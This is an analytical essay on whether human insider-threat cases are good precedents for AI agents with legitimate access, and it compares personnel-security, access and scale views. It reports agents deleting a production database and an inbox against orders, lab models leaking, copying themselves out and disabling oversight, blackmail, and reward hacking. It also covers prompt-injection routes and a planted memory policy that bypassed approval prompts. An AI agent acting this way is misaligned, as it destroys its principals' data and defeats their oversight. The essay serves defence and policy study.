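# Human insider threat cases as precedents for misaligned AI with legitimate access

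## Insiders, privileged access and AI agents that hold credentials

Insider risk is the risk that someone trusted with access to an organization's systems, premises or information uses that access to do harm, intentionally or not. Insiders have usually been employees or contractors, but companies and governments now also give access to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that can act through tools and accounts as well as answer questions. Such an agent may have an account on a company's database, a valid key and permission to change records. It need not break in to do harm, so defences that keep strangers out don't stop it. The question is how well past cases of human insiders indicate what these agents might do and what would stop them.

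In 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the entire production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive claimed that the agent could get past the guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is the company's own account, but if it is right, no outsider was involved and the agent already had the permission it used.

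### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from office security and predates AI agents. Misalignment comes from AI research.

| Term | Meaning | Example from an office |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | A person or AI agent that an organization has trusted with access to something it values | A payroll clerk with a login to the salary system |
| Legitimate access | Access the organization granted, as opposed to access gained by breaking in | The clerk opens the salary file with her own login |
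| Privileged access | Rights to change a system, its users or its records | An IT administrator can reset anyone's password |
| Credential | A password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is acting | A backup program presents a long secret key to the file server |
| Revocation | Taking access away so that it no longer works anywhere | IT closes a leaver's account, logs out her phone and changes the shared passwords she knew |
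| Least privilege | Granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it | An auditor can read one year's invoices for two weeks |
| Two-person rule | A requirement that two separate people approve or carry out a dangerous action | One employee enters a large payment and another releases it |
| AI agent | A system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and accounts, beyond answering questions | A program reads complaints, looks up the orders and issues refunds |
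| Misalignment | A gap between what an AI model pursues and what its developer or user intended | An agent with orders to cut the queue of support tickets closes them unsolved |

The term "legitimate access" refers only to how the access was obtained. A clerk who was given access to the salary file still has legitimate access while sending it to a friend.

Revoking an agent's access means ending its open sessions as well as cancelling its credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), on a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, describes organizations that can cancel an agent's credentials at once but need more time to end a session it has already opened. Least privilege is also difficult to maintain because permissions add up. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a catalogue of the risks of machine accounts, uses the term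 "cross-system privilege accumulation" for agents combining separately approved grants into access that nobody approved as a whole. For example, an agent allowed to read the directors' diaries and to send email outside the company can send the diaries to anyone, though each permission looked harmless to whoever approved it.

The US National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body that develops government policy on the subject, defines an insider threat as the threat that someone "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly, their authorized access" to a government resource. The definition includes unintended harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts.

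Because of the word "unwittingly", the PocketOS deletion can count as insider harm whether or not the agent has intentions, and whether it was misaligned or simply made a mistake, which is hard to tell from a single bad step. But a faulty backup script with too many rights can also destroy files unwittingly, and nobody calls the script an insider. A PCQuest article based on an interview with Pankit Desai, who heads the security company Sequretek, draws a reasonable line between an ordinary service account, which supports a defined process, and an agent, which may interpret instructions and choose its own actions. Official definitions still mostly exclude agents, since they refer to "someone" or "a person".

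### Four kinds of harm

Official lists of insider harm are long and overlap. For comparing people with agents it helps to sort by what the organization loses.

Sabotage deprives an organization of a working system or its data. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, a US association for intelligence and national security, uses the word only for destruction that the insider specifically intends as harm. An agent's unintended deletion belongs in this category too, because whoever has to restore the database cares less about intent than a court does.

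An insider who refuses to hand over control of a system can leave its owner unable to direct it, even while it keeps running undamaged. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, did this when he denied the city administrative control over parts of its network.

Disclosure means the organization loses a secret. US officials distinguish leaks, which are deliberate disclosures to the media, from accidental spills. Neither can be undone, though a deletion sometimes can. Fraud or theft means the organization loses money, goods or technology. A human thief normally expects to gain something, but an AI agent that pays a false invoice may gain nothing, because the money goes to the outsider who fooled it.

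Sabotage, leaks and lockouts need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another more likely. A backup that the insider cannot reach will undo sabotage but do nothing about a leak. Appointing a second administrator makes a lockout much harder but adds one more person who could copy the files.

Agents could in principle do all four. In research settings, models have shown early forms of sabotage and unauthorized disclosure and have tried to copy themselves to outside systems, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. The memorandum also lists attempts to disable oversight, which are the nearest match to a refusal to hand over control. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues caution that behaviour in an adversarial test may not appear in deployment.

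### How widely agents hold credentials

There is no good published census of the credentials AI agents hold, and most of the available numbers come from companies that sell a remedy. The survey with the best sample covers all AI use, not just agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used this US Census Bureau survey, which had about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. The paper reports that about 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, since large firms use AI more.

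Postman, which sells software for working with APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), reports a higher figure for a narrower use of agents. In its survey of 8,953 developers, architects and executives, 25.1% of organizations ran agents that call APIs in production, according to *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か* (2026), from Japan's ITmedia. The two figures are compatible because Postman surveyed people worldwide who work with APIs, but that also makes its figure weak evidence about businesses in general. The survey is more useful on how those organizations handle credentials: 39.7% had not started on credentials and identity for agents, and 30.1% let agents share credentials with ordinary API clients. Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent, according to Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026).

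Whose identity does an agent use when it acts? The most detailed answer comes from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, the report of a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Many organizations used several arrangements at once:

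- 52% gave agents an application or workload identity, the kind that ordinary software uses
- 43% had them use a shared or generic service account
- 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity
- 31% let it operate under a human user's identity

These agents were also used outside test environments. Some 56% of respondents had agents working with internal applications or APIs, 44% with cloud infrastructure and 35% with development pipelines, which move software changes into use. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. The 74% figure reflects opinion, but the respondents' jobs require them to know what access agents have.

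Records of actual connections support the same conclusion. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, a company that tracks which AI tools employees connect to company systems. Customers that had any agents had a median of seven. Agents often ran on the key of the employee who built them, or on standing permission an employee had granted by clicking "allow", so the employee appears in the logs instead of the agent. At least one Anthropic integration turned up in 74% of organizations, and an OpenAI integration in 67%. These figures are not counts of agents, since an integration may only read someone's files, but they do show that many organizations had connected tools from both suppliers.

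Some agents can also spend money. In July and August 2026, EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at large organizations that already use agents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

Surveys differ widely on how many organizations can quickly revoke an AI agent's access. In the EY survey, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, reports that 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Anyone who can act immediately can also act within an hour, so the gap must come from the samples, the wording or what executives believe about their own systems. EY's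 question also accepted a halt without revocation, and Gravitee sells a platform for managing agents. Baron found 29% "very confident" of rapid revocation. None of the three surveys timed respondents revoking access, so none of these figures should be treated as a measured rate.

Counts of government AI use are large but vague. More than 1.7 million US defence personnel have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. They have built over half a million custom agents there, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored article about Google's own agent builder. It is unclear how many of those agents can do more than summarize documents. Pistillo and colleagues report that personnel's agents are authorized to work with the department's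 most sensitive unclassified data, and that AI models also run on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command has agents working on the Army's part of the defence network, and its commander said a human has been in the loop for all of that work so far. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 federal agencies in the 2025 inventory, 1,818 of them deployed or piloted, but the inventory mixes chatbots and data analytics with everything else.

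### What a precedent can and cannot show

AI agents hold a good deal of access, and human insider cases can show what harm such access allows. One case is enough to prove that a harm is possible. If a single administrator once locked a city out of part of its own network, then an arrangement that lets one administrator do so is dangerous, whatever the other administrators are like. A well-documented case also gives the order of events, including which permission the insider used, when anyone noticed, which check failed, and what finally stopped the insider. Knowing what stopped the insider is useful, although a measure that worked once may have worked by luck.

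No collection of cases shows how often insiders do harm, because court records and inquiries don't count the people who held similar access and did nothing wrong. They also include only cases that somebody detected and made public. Pistillo and colleagues mention in passing that some insiders hid their actions for decades, citing the case of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state. Any list of known insiders compiled while he was undetected would have left him out.

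Suppose, for illustration, that an industry knows of ten harmful insiders. The true number is about twenty if it catches half of all harmful insiders, and about two hundred if it catches one in twenty, but the ten known cases would be the same either way. Uneven detection also distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. Organizations notice a wiped database or a lockout the same day, but they may miss a copied file because the original is still in place. If they detect nine in ten acts of sabotage but only one in ten quiet disclosures, equal numbers of known cases would mean that disclosures were actually nine times as common.

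Cases that safeguards stopped are also often missing from the record. When a second approver rejects a fraudulent payment, the matter may end in a private conversation and rarely leads to a public inquiry. The record therefore leans towards insiders who were not stopped early but were careless or conspicuous enough to be discovered. Studies of insiders mostly have to start from the same known cases, so they share much of this bias.

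Nobody has a base rate for AI agents that misuse their access, meaning the share of agents that would do so before any are tested for it, and surveys of AI incidents do not provide one. In Gravitee's survey, 52% of organizations reported an agent-related incident, compared with 65% in a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by IT Brew. The figure was 99% in EY's survey, which also counted near misses and wrong actions that someone blocked in time, and did not measure severity. Human insider cases cannot provide a substitute, because there is no base rate for human insiders either.

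### Four views of the human record

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the human cases imply. Pistillo and colleagues argue for the personnel view, that AI agents should come under the same insider-risk programmes as staff. The head of Army Cyber Command came close to this view when he said his command treats each agent "just like a human operator" (The Vanguard USA, *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*).

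On the partial-transfer view, some personnel security concepts, perhaps including least privilege, apply to AI, but others, such as the deterrent effect of prison, do not.

On the access view, the fault lies in the permissions granted, and the insider's motives matter little. PocketOS's mistake, on this view, was the blanket permission to delete, whatever went on inside the model.

One view is that scale makes a model acting in many places a different threat from any individual insider, because a flaw in the model affects every account it holds. *Who Governs the Machine?* comes closest to this view when it warns of data theft at speeds and volumes that no human insider could match.

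## The view that insider-risk practice is the right guide

The US government has spent more than a decade building programmes to catch trusted people who misuse their access. Proponents of the personnel view think those programmes should now cover AI agents too. Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case for this in their June 2026 memorandum, where they call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their claim concerns high-stakes settings, mainly government agencies and contractors that let models work with sensitive information.

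### The argument for the personnel view

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definition of insider risk to two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security. Neither requires a motive, so a model that meets both is an insider risk whether or not it has one.

Their evidence for the access element is mostly the spread of models onto military networks. They also point out that US guidance counts an insider's "special understanding" of an organization as part of authorized access. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses AI models to scan for exploitable weaknesses, and a model doing that work has access to a list of them.

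For the element of harmful action, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviour from AI experiments to official categories of insider harm. A model that secretly reports its employer's conduct to the press would be committing a leak if the material were secret, and blackmail could also be a leak. A model that copies itself to an outside computer could be stealing government property. They also list behaviour that has no category of its own but would make the other harms worse, such as secretly gaining access to a restricted tool or lying about past actions.

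Official definitions of insider threat mostly refer to people and so leave out AI agents. An agency could therefore follow its insider-threat policy perfectly and never check its AI agents. Proponents of this view suggest that models may pose a higher risk than staff, because staff are at least monitored under an insider-threat programme.

CISA revised its main insider threat guide in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers people who use AI to deceive employees but not the risk from AI systems themselves.

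Some practitioners also want a single programme for practical reasons. SC Media's column *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, holds that agents don't need a second, dedicated programme. Whether a person or an agent was using the account, an investigator looking at an odd download has to find out what the account did and whether it matters. The column's author runs an insider-risk company that hosted Venables at its booth, so he has an interest in the answer.

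### What the six human cases do for the argument

Pistillo and colleagues cite six people, mainly to show what authorized access looks like. Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI, Ana Montes was a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Edward Snowden was an NSA contractor, and Harold Martin was an IT specialist at a defence contractor. Terry Childs, the San Francisco engineer, is the only one of the six whose access did not involve national secrets.

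Four of the cases also illustrate kinds of harm. Two are Hanssen's espionage and Childs's lockout. In the other two, Manning sent classified reports to an online outlet, and Harold Martin kept secret material at home and in his car. Snowden and Montes appear only as examples of access.

The cases are good evidence that authorized access is sufficient for serious harm, in jobs as different as counterintelligence and network maintenance, but they give much weaker support to the proposed remedy. Officials had vetted five of the six insiders and given them classified access. Snowden and Harold Martin came to light in 2013 and 2016, after the government had ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. Pistillo and colleagues write that the US has dealt with human insiders "successfully", but they give no measure of that success, and it can't be measured from six failures alone.

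### The US programmes it would extend

In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies with classified information to set up these programmes. The same order created the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to help them. A policy and a set of minimum standards followed in November 2012. The aim, according to the Obama administration's *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), was to deter, detect and mitigate "actions by employees" that might threaten national security.

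The minimum standards require agencies to monitor how employees use classified networks, train staff to recognize insider threats, and protect employees' privacy and civil liberties. Agencies must also be able to gather threat information and analyse it centrally, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* (2012). Central analysis may be the most useful of these requirements for AI agents, because it combines facts that mean little separately. For example, a manager may know that an employee is angry, while the IT department knows that he copied 4,000 files on Sunday.

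Other rules govern who gets access. Officials called adjudicators apply a single set of guidelines, in force since June 2017, to everyone who needs a clearance. They weigh all reliable information about a person's life, favourable and unfavourable, an approach that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the whole-person concept. The U.S. Army's *Allegiance to the United States* page lists 13 subjects for them to consider. An agency could test an AI model on a few of these, such as how it handles protected information and uses IT systems. Foreign influence might become a question about who built and trained the model. But the list also includes alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour and personal finances, where an adjudicator would have nothing to examine.

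The rule on doubtful cases would be harder to apply to a model than any single guideline. An older version of the guidelines in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires officials to resolve any doubt about access in favour of national security. In an earlier memorandum, Apollo Research points out that a lack of evidence that a model is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) doesn't strictly prove that it isn't. If some doubt always remains, a strict reading of the rule would keep every model away from classified material. It would keep every person away too, except that adjudicators have decades of experience of how much doubt is normal in a person, which they lack for models.

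Continuous vetting repeats the checks while someone holds a clearance, and monitoring software records what they do on classified networks. Programmes also try to help people who seem to be heading for trouble before they do any damage. Pistillo and colleagues name these measures and the adjudicative guidelines as practice worth adapting, and make three recommendations for models. The table puts each measure beside the recommendation closest to it, though Pistillo and colleagues don't pair the two lists themselves.

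| Measure for cleared staff | Closest recommendation for AI models |
|---|---|
| Adjudicators weigh a person's record before granting access | Test the model adversarially, in conditions that match its particular job, to find out whether it can and will misuse its access |
| Officials keep vetting people who hold a clearance | Monitor the model continuously once it is in use |
| Software records activity on classified networks | Use the same monitoring to report and block harmful actions promptly |
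| Programme staff step in to help someone at risk of doing harm | None |
| None on their list | Add control measures that prevent harm even if the model evades both testing and monitoring |

The recommendation on control measures assumes that the model may be hostile without anyone having noticed. This is closer to the access view than to personnel security, which is mostly about judging whether someone deserves trust. Pistillo and colleagues also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, much as an employee can lose a clearance for certain conduct.

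Many organizations would begin with little ability to monitor their AI agents. The FedScoop commentary *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a DCSA bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organizations had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing.

### The partial-transfer view

Paul Martin used to head the British government body that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". They then replace "person" with "entity" and find that the definition still works.

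Martin and Mercer want a qualified comparison between people and AI systems, and they don't conclude that the two are alike inside. They point out that biologists learned to be wary of attributing human traits to animals but later found some comparisons useful. Comparing AI systems to human insiders should likewise suggest what to look for in an AI insider, and someone then has to check whether the suggestion holds.

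They sort known human cases by five main variables, including intentionality and access, which are described below. When they compare people with AI, they add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. They warn that the variables overlap, since an insider who hides something is usually acting on purpose.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of resetting staff passwords. An employee who can't log in writes to the agent, which checks who is asking, sets a temporary password and closes the ticket. Human help-desk workers do the same job with the same system access.

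**Intentionality.** A human insider acts intentionally if he knows that an action is illicit and harmful and does it anyway. For a language model, Martin and Mercer look instead at its design and instructions, and they allow that harmful behaviour may be implicit in a goal or emerge without anyone planning it. If the company scores its agent on how fast it closes tickets, skipping the identity check serves the goal even though nobody asked for that. So the variable can be applied to AI, but only with a changed definition. Martin and Mercer don't seem fully settled on it. In a January 2025 RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they wrote that some models could already scheme. In their October article they deny that misleading output is a sign of scheming, on the grounds that language models lack consciousness in the human sense. Without settling that question,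 the company can check whether the agent skips more identity checks when nobody reviews its tickets.

**External influence** carries over well. A criminal can bribe or threaten a worker. With the agent, he can write a ticket that it mistakes for an instruction, which is a prompt injection. Either way, an outsider chooses whose password to reset. Martin and Mercer think the human insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outsider recruits and directs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy with human insiders "precise" but describes the worst ones differently, as people who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals. The difference affects what the company should do, because filtering the tickets protects the agent from outsiders but does not correct a fault that came from training.

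**Covertness.** Capable human insiders hide what they do. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be even harder to detect, because they work faster, are unfamiliar to us and may have learned from every published insider case. Martin and Mercer give no detection rates to support this prediction. The help-desk agent could also go unnoticed without hiding anything, because a wrongful reset looks the same in the log as the hundreds of proper ones.

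**Timing.** Most known human insiders turned after they joined. An agent can go wrong before or after deployment, so the distinction applies to agents too. One route after deployment is what Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep changing an agent's instructions. For example, one developer might tell a help-desk agent to be quicker with executives, and another might tell it not to ask travelling staff for their employee numbers. After a year of such changes, little of the identity check may remain. It is not known whether most harmful agents also turn after deployment. Upgrades complicate the comparison further because a company may replace the model but leave the account and its permissions unchanged. Martin and Mercer warn of extra risk when an upgraded system doesn't get the same scrutiny as the original.

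**Access** carries over from human insiders to AI agents more directly than any other variable. For both, a seemingly minor permission can give broad access. A help desk worker or agent that can reset an administrator's password can log in as the administrator and reach whatever that account can reach. Martin and Mercer expect both workers and agents to gain access over time. Employees often keep old rights when they change jobs, and an agent might tell its manager that it can't do its work without new ones. Martin and Mercer also expect AI insiders to have more information than people on average, because organizations deploy AI to process large volumes of it.

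**Vulnerability** is the variable that explains why an outsider's influence works. It applies to AI agents as well as human workers, but the particular weaknesses often differ. Psychologists have studied human weaknesses for decades, while researchers understand those of language models much less well. Some overlap, since models respond to flattery, and a story about an executive stranded at an airport might fool both the worker and the agent. Others don't, since a criminal could offer to pay a worker's debts but an agent has none, and only the agent is likely to obey a line of white text at the bottom of an email.

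People and AI agents differ in physicality, at least for now. A help-desk worker can carry a laptop out of the building or attack a colleague. An AI agent can cause physical damage only through another system, for example by giving a stranger the password of the engineer who controls the heating plant. Martin and Mercer expect robots and drones to narrow the difference quickly.

**Accountability** hardly carries over. A company can dismiss a worker and a court can punish him, but it is unclear what holding an AI agent accountable would mean. Martin and Mercer add that there is no agreement on who should answer in its place. After a disastrous reset, the company, the model's supplier and whoever wrote the instructions could all blame one another. They therefore aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system, rather than at the system itself.

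Martin and Mercer's protective measures transfer to AI just as unevenly. Before hiring someone, an employer may check identity papers, criminal records and work history. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they offer analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, resembles a CV. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems as a sort of criminal record. Measures for existing staff adapt more easily. Colleagues often notice when someone behaves oddly, and Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different suppliers could similarly check one another's output. The company could have another supplier's model review each reset before it takes effect.

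### Does the same effect justify the same treatment?

Suppose a criminal gets into the payroll system because the help desk reset a password it should not have. The loss is the same whether he bribed a worker or fooled an AI agent, and so is most of the response. The company has to lock the account, end its open sessions and find out what he saw. In either case, the company could have limited the loss by requiring a second person to approve any reset of a payroll or administrator account.

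Prevention differs because it has to act on causes. Checking the worker's debts might have given some warning of the bribe, but the agent has no debts. Separating instructions from ticket text more effectively might have protected the agent, but it would not have prevented the bribe. The same effect therefore justifies the same access limits and emergency response, but not the same screening.

Pistillo and colleagues partly accept this. They write of adapting personnel measures, and their recommendations leave out everything that depends on a person's life history. This puts them closer to Martin and Mercer than the phrase "functionally indistinguishable" suggests. The phrase is also stronger than what they show, because risk depends on both the likelihood and the kind of harm, and they show only that the kinds of harm match.

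The remaining dispute is largely about which office should be in charge of AI agents. US agencies currently treat agents as a cybersecurity matter. CISA and its partners advise organizations to fit the risks of agents into their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology have listed ten practices for incidents involving rogue agents. Agents are therefore more governed than talk of a coverage gap implies, although the ten practices are voluntary.

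The best argument for involving the insider-threat office is its duty to combine information from different sources. At the company with the help-desk agent, one employee complains about a reset she never requested, the IT department sees a login from an unfamiliar country, and a developer remembers changing the agent's instructions on Monday. A security team that looks only at logins would miss the complaint and the changed instructions. This is a good reason to extend central analysis to agents, whether or not they resemble employees.

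### How good the evidence is

Both pairs of arguments rely heavily on laboratory tests of AI. Pistillo and colleagues are cautious about what such tests prove, but they think the mere possibility of similar behaviour in real use justifies preparing now. They also cite three incidents outside the laboratory in which an agent deleted emails, files or a database that its user wanted to keep. The losses were real, but the incidents look more like mistakes than like the leaks and blackmail described elsewhere in the memorandum.

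Martin and Mercer are more sceptical of the tests. They call one well-known blackmail experiment contrived, because it gave the model something like a survival goal and no ethical option. Their own list of known AI insiders consists of three laboratory studies and a robot that led other robots out of a Shanghai showroom, and they accept that such cases have explanations that don't involve intent to deceive. They also urge caution about claims that nobody has independently verified, since technology companies pay for much of the research.

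They also criticize their own field. Many personnel security practices have "little solid basis in evidence", they wrote in the RUSI commentary, and practitioners still struggle to find valid signs that someone is becoming a threat. Even narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk. This lack of evidence is a problem for both views. An agency that extended its vetting to AI models would be relying on a practice whose effect on people it can't measure, and picking out the parts that transfer to AI doesn't help much if nobody knows which parts work.

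Models are easier to test than people. The company could send its help-desk agent 10,000 fake requests after every change to its instructions and count the wrongful resets, which no human worker would tolerate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* claims that no test before deployment can detect a true AI insider. But this follows from its definition of one as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong only in use. The definition leaves open how many agents are like that, and the 10,000 requests would still catch an agent that hands out passwords to anyone who asks.

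## The view that the insider comparison misleads

Supporters of the access view and the scale view both doubt that human insiders are the right place to start. On the access view, the comparison makes an ordinary problem of excess permissions sound like a problem of character. On the scale view, it makes a new problem sound familiar, even though an AI system, unlike any employee, can work in thousands of organizations at once.

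### The case for the access view

Suppose a finance manager has an agent process travel claims under her login, which also gives it access to the salary file. A receipt arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent emails the salary file to a stranger. On the access view, it hardly matters whether the agent was disloyal, manipulated or confused, because it never needed the salary file to process travel claims.

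*Your newest insider risk has legitimate access*, an article by the security vendor Nebulock, lists public incidents and attributes the damage in all of them to "capability and access, not intent". In one, from February 2026, the agent OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox despite orders to confirm before acting. This incident supports the access view well because, unlike an order, a mail system that refuses to delete anything without confirmation doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the list can't show that intent is unimportant, because every insider incident involves access by definition.

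Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the most prominent person close to this view. According to Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*, in an essay of 10 October 2026 he leaves aside whether models share their developers' aims and proposes an engineer's approach. He relies on the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that control its permissions.

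Nadella uses the word "insider" in his title, and Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him applying it to "any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems". His reason, which does not depend on loyalty, is that any such actor can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Someone can therefore call AI agents insiders and still think that judging their character is a waste of time.

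### Identity and permissions for agents

Supporters of the access view want the travel-claims agent to have its own identity. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) argued that agents can still be managed with established security principles. Its author, Charlie Bell, wanted every agent to have an ID, an accountable owner and no access beyond its role, according to IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'*. If the agent has a separate identity, the log shows that the agent, not the manager, opened the salary file.

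Giving an agent a separate identity does little good if it still inherits all its user's rights. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that gives an agent only the permissions its current task requires, then reduces or removes them when the task changes or ends. If the agent starts to behave suspiciously, the company can limit it to read-only access or require a person to approve important steps.

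The company must also be able to disable the agent quickly. This is easier once the agent has its own identity, because the company can then contain it without locking out the employee. Microsoft claims this advantage for its system in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. According to a summary in Microsoft's *securing ai*, the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report treats the time needed to cut off a compromised agent as a metric. Such measurements would be better evidence than the surveys that ask executives how confident they are in revocation.

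Microsoft sells products for nearly all of this. Abdo (2026) announced several of them on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays a TechCrunch writer's complaint that the approach is self-serving, because Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models and wants customers to buy its security tools. Separate identities could still be a good idea, but these commercial interests are a reason to look for support from people who don't sell such products.

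### What NIST and CISA have published

Some of that support comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February. In it, NIST outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents (NIST, 2026) and asks industry and government how organizations should identify and control those agents (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper is a consultation and sets no standard. It drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

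In a post based on those comments, NIST writes that many of the difficulties are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". This supports the access view's claim that the problem is familiar, but it is less encouraging about the remedy, since organizations still haven't fixed these issues for ordinary accounts.

On 1 May 2026 CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on adopting agents. The agencies warn organizations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks, according to TechInformed. This advice fits the access view, but CISA's list of new risks also includes "emergent behaviors" and gaps in accountability, neither of which is a matter of permissions. The agencies also define agentic systems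 partly by their reliance on a model to interpret and reason about the world (McMurrough, Skeath and Ramirez, 2026, *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*). An agent with few access rights could still meet that part of the definition.

### How far least privilege can go

Least privilege works well for narrow jobs. If an agent's job is to close the accounts of people who leave the company, the company can wait until the personnel department confirms a departure, then give the agent permission to disable that one account for the next ten minutes only, after which the permission expires. Even a badly misaligned agent could do little with that permission.

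Access is harder to restrict for an agent that repairs outages. A fault at 3 a.m. may lie in any of 200 servers, so to be useful the agent needs permission to alter all of them immediately, and that permission also allows it to damage them. Limiting its access to ten minutes shortens the period in which it could do harm, but wiping all 200 servers may take less time than that. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* makes the more general point that agents need fairly extensive permissions to work properly.

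The company could require a person to approve each destructive step, but this would slow the repair. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to test them, saw approval prompts fail, according to the summary of the Digital Defense Report. In some cases, a false policy planted in the agent's memory bypassed them. A prompt provides little control if the agent can skip it, and TechRadar quotes Abdo as saying that the controls must be outside the model.

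Better control of credentials also does little to keep hostile text away from an agent. In Microsoft's data on attacks against AI systems in its Azure cloud, malicious links made up 52% of observed activity, while abuse of identities and credentials made up 10%. These shares describe what attackers tried and don't show which attempts did the most damage. Still, they suggest that outsiders mostly try to feed an AI system malicious material and seldom need to steal its credentials. Permissions determine how much the agent can do once it has read that material.

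After the company has removed every right the job doesn't need, it still has to know whether the agent will use the remaining rights properly. That depends on the model, which the access view doesn't address. Microsoft doesn't entirely avoid the question. Bell's 2025 post paired containment with alignment, and Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, now wants security systems to check why an agent is taking an action and whether it fits the intent of the task, according to Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*. For an agent with an administrator's rights, this again means examining something very like motive.

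### The case for the scale view

A corrupt administrator is one person, and if the company dismisses him, his replacement will have different faults. But if it shuts down an AI agent and starts another on the same model, any fault in the model remains, both there and in every other organization that uses the model. Nudge Security's customer data suggest that there may be many such organizations.

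Gallot's own post of 19 October 2026 comes close to this view. "Unfortunately, frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted," she wrote, referring to the most capable models. She argues that developers train models to get results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. She adds that developers don't optimize models for an organization's norms or judgment. Vetting people assumes that some candidates are safer than others, but if she is right, choosing a supplier carefully won't remove the risk.

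"Cannot be trusted" could mean that models misbehave more than employees do, but the published extracts from Gallot's post give no rates that would show this. It could also mean that nobody should rely on a model without independent checks. Banks apply the same rule to large payments, even when the clerk handling them has a spotless record. This milder reading is enough to justify everything Microsoft proposes, and it applies to employees too.

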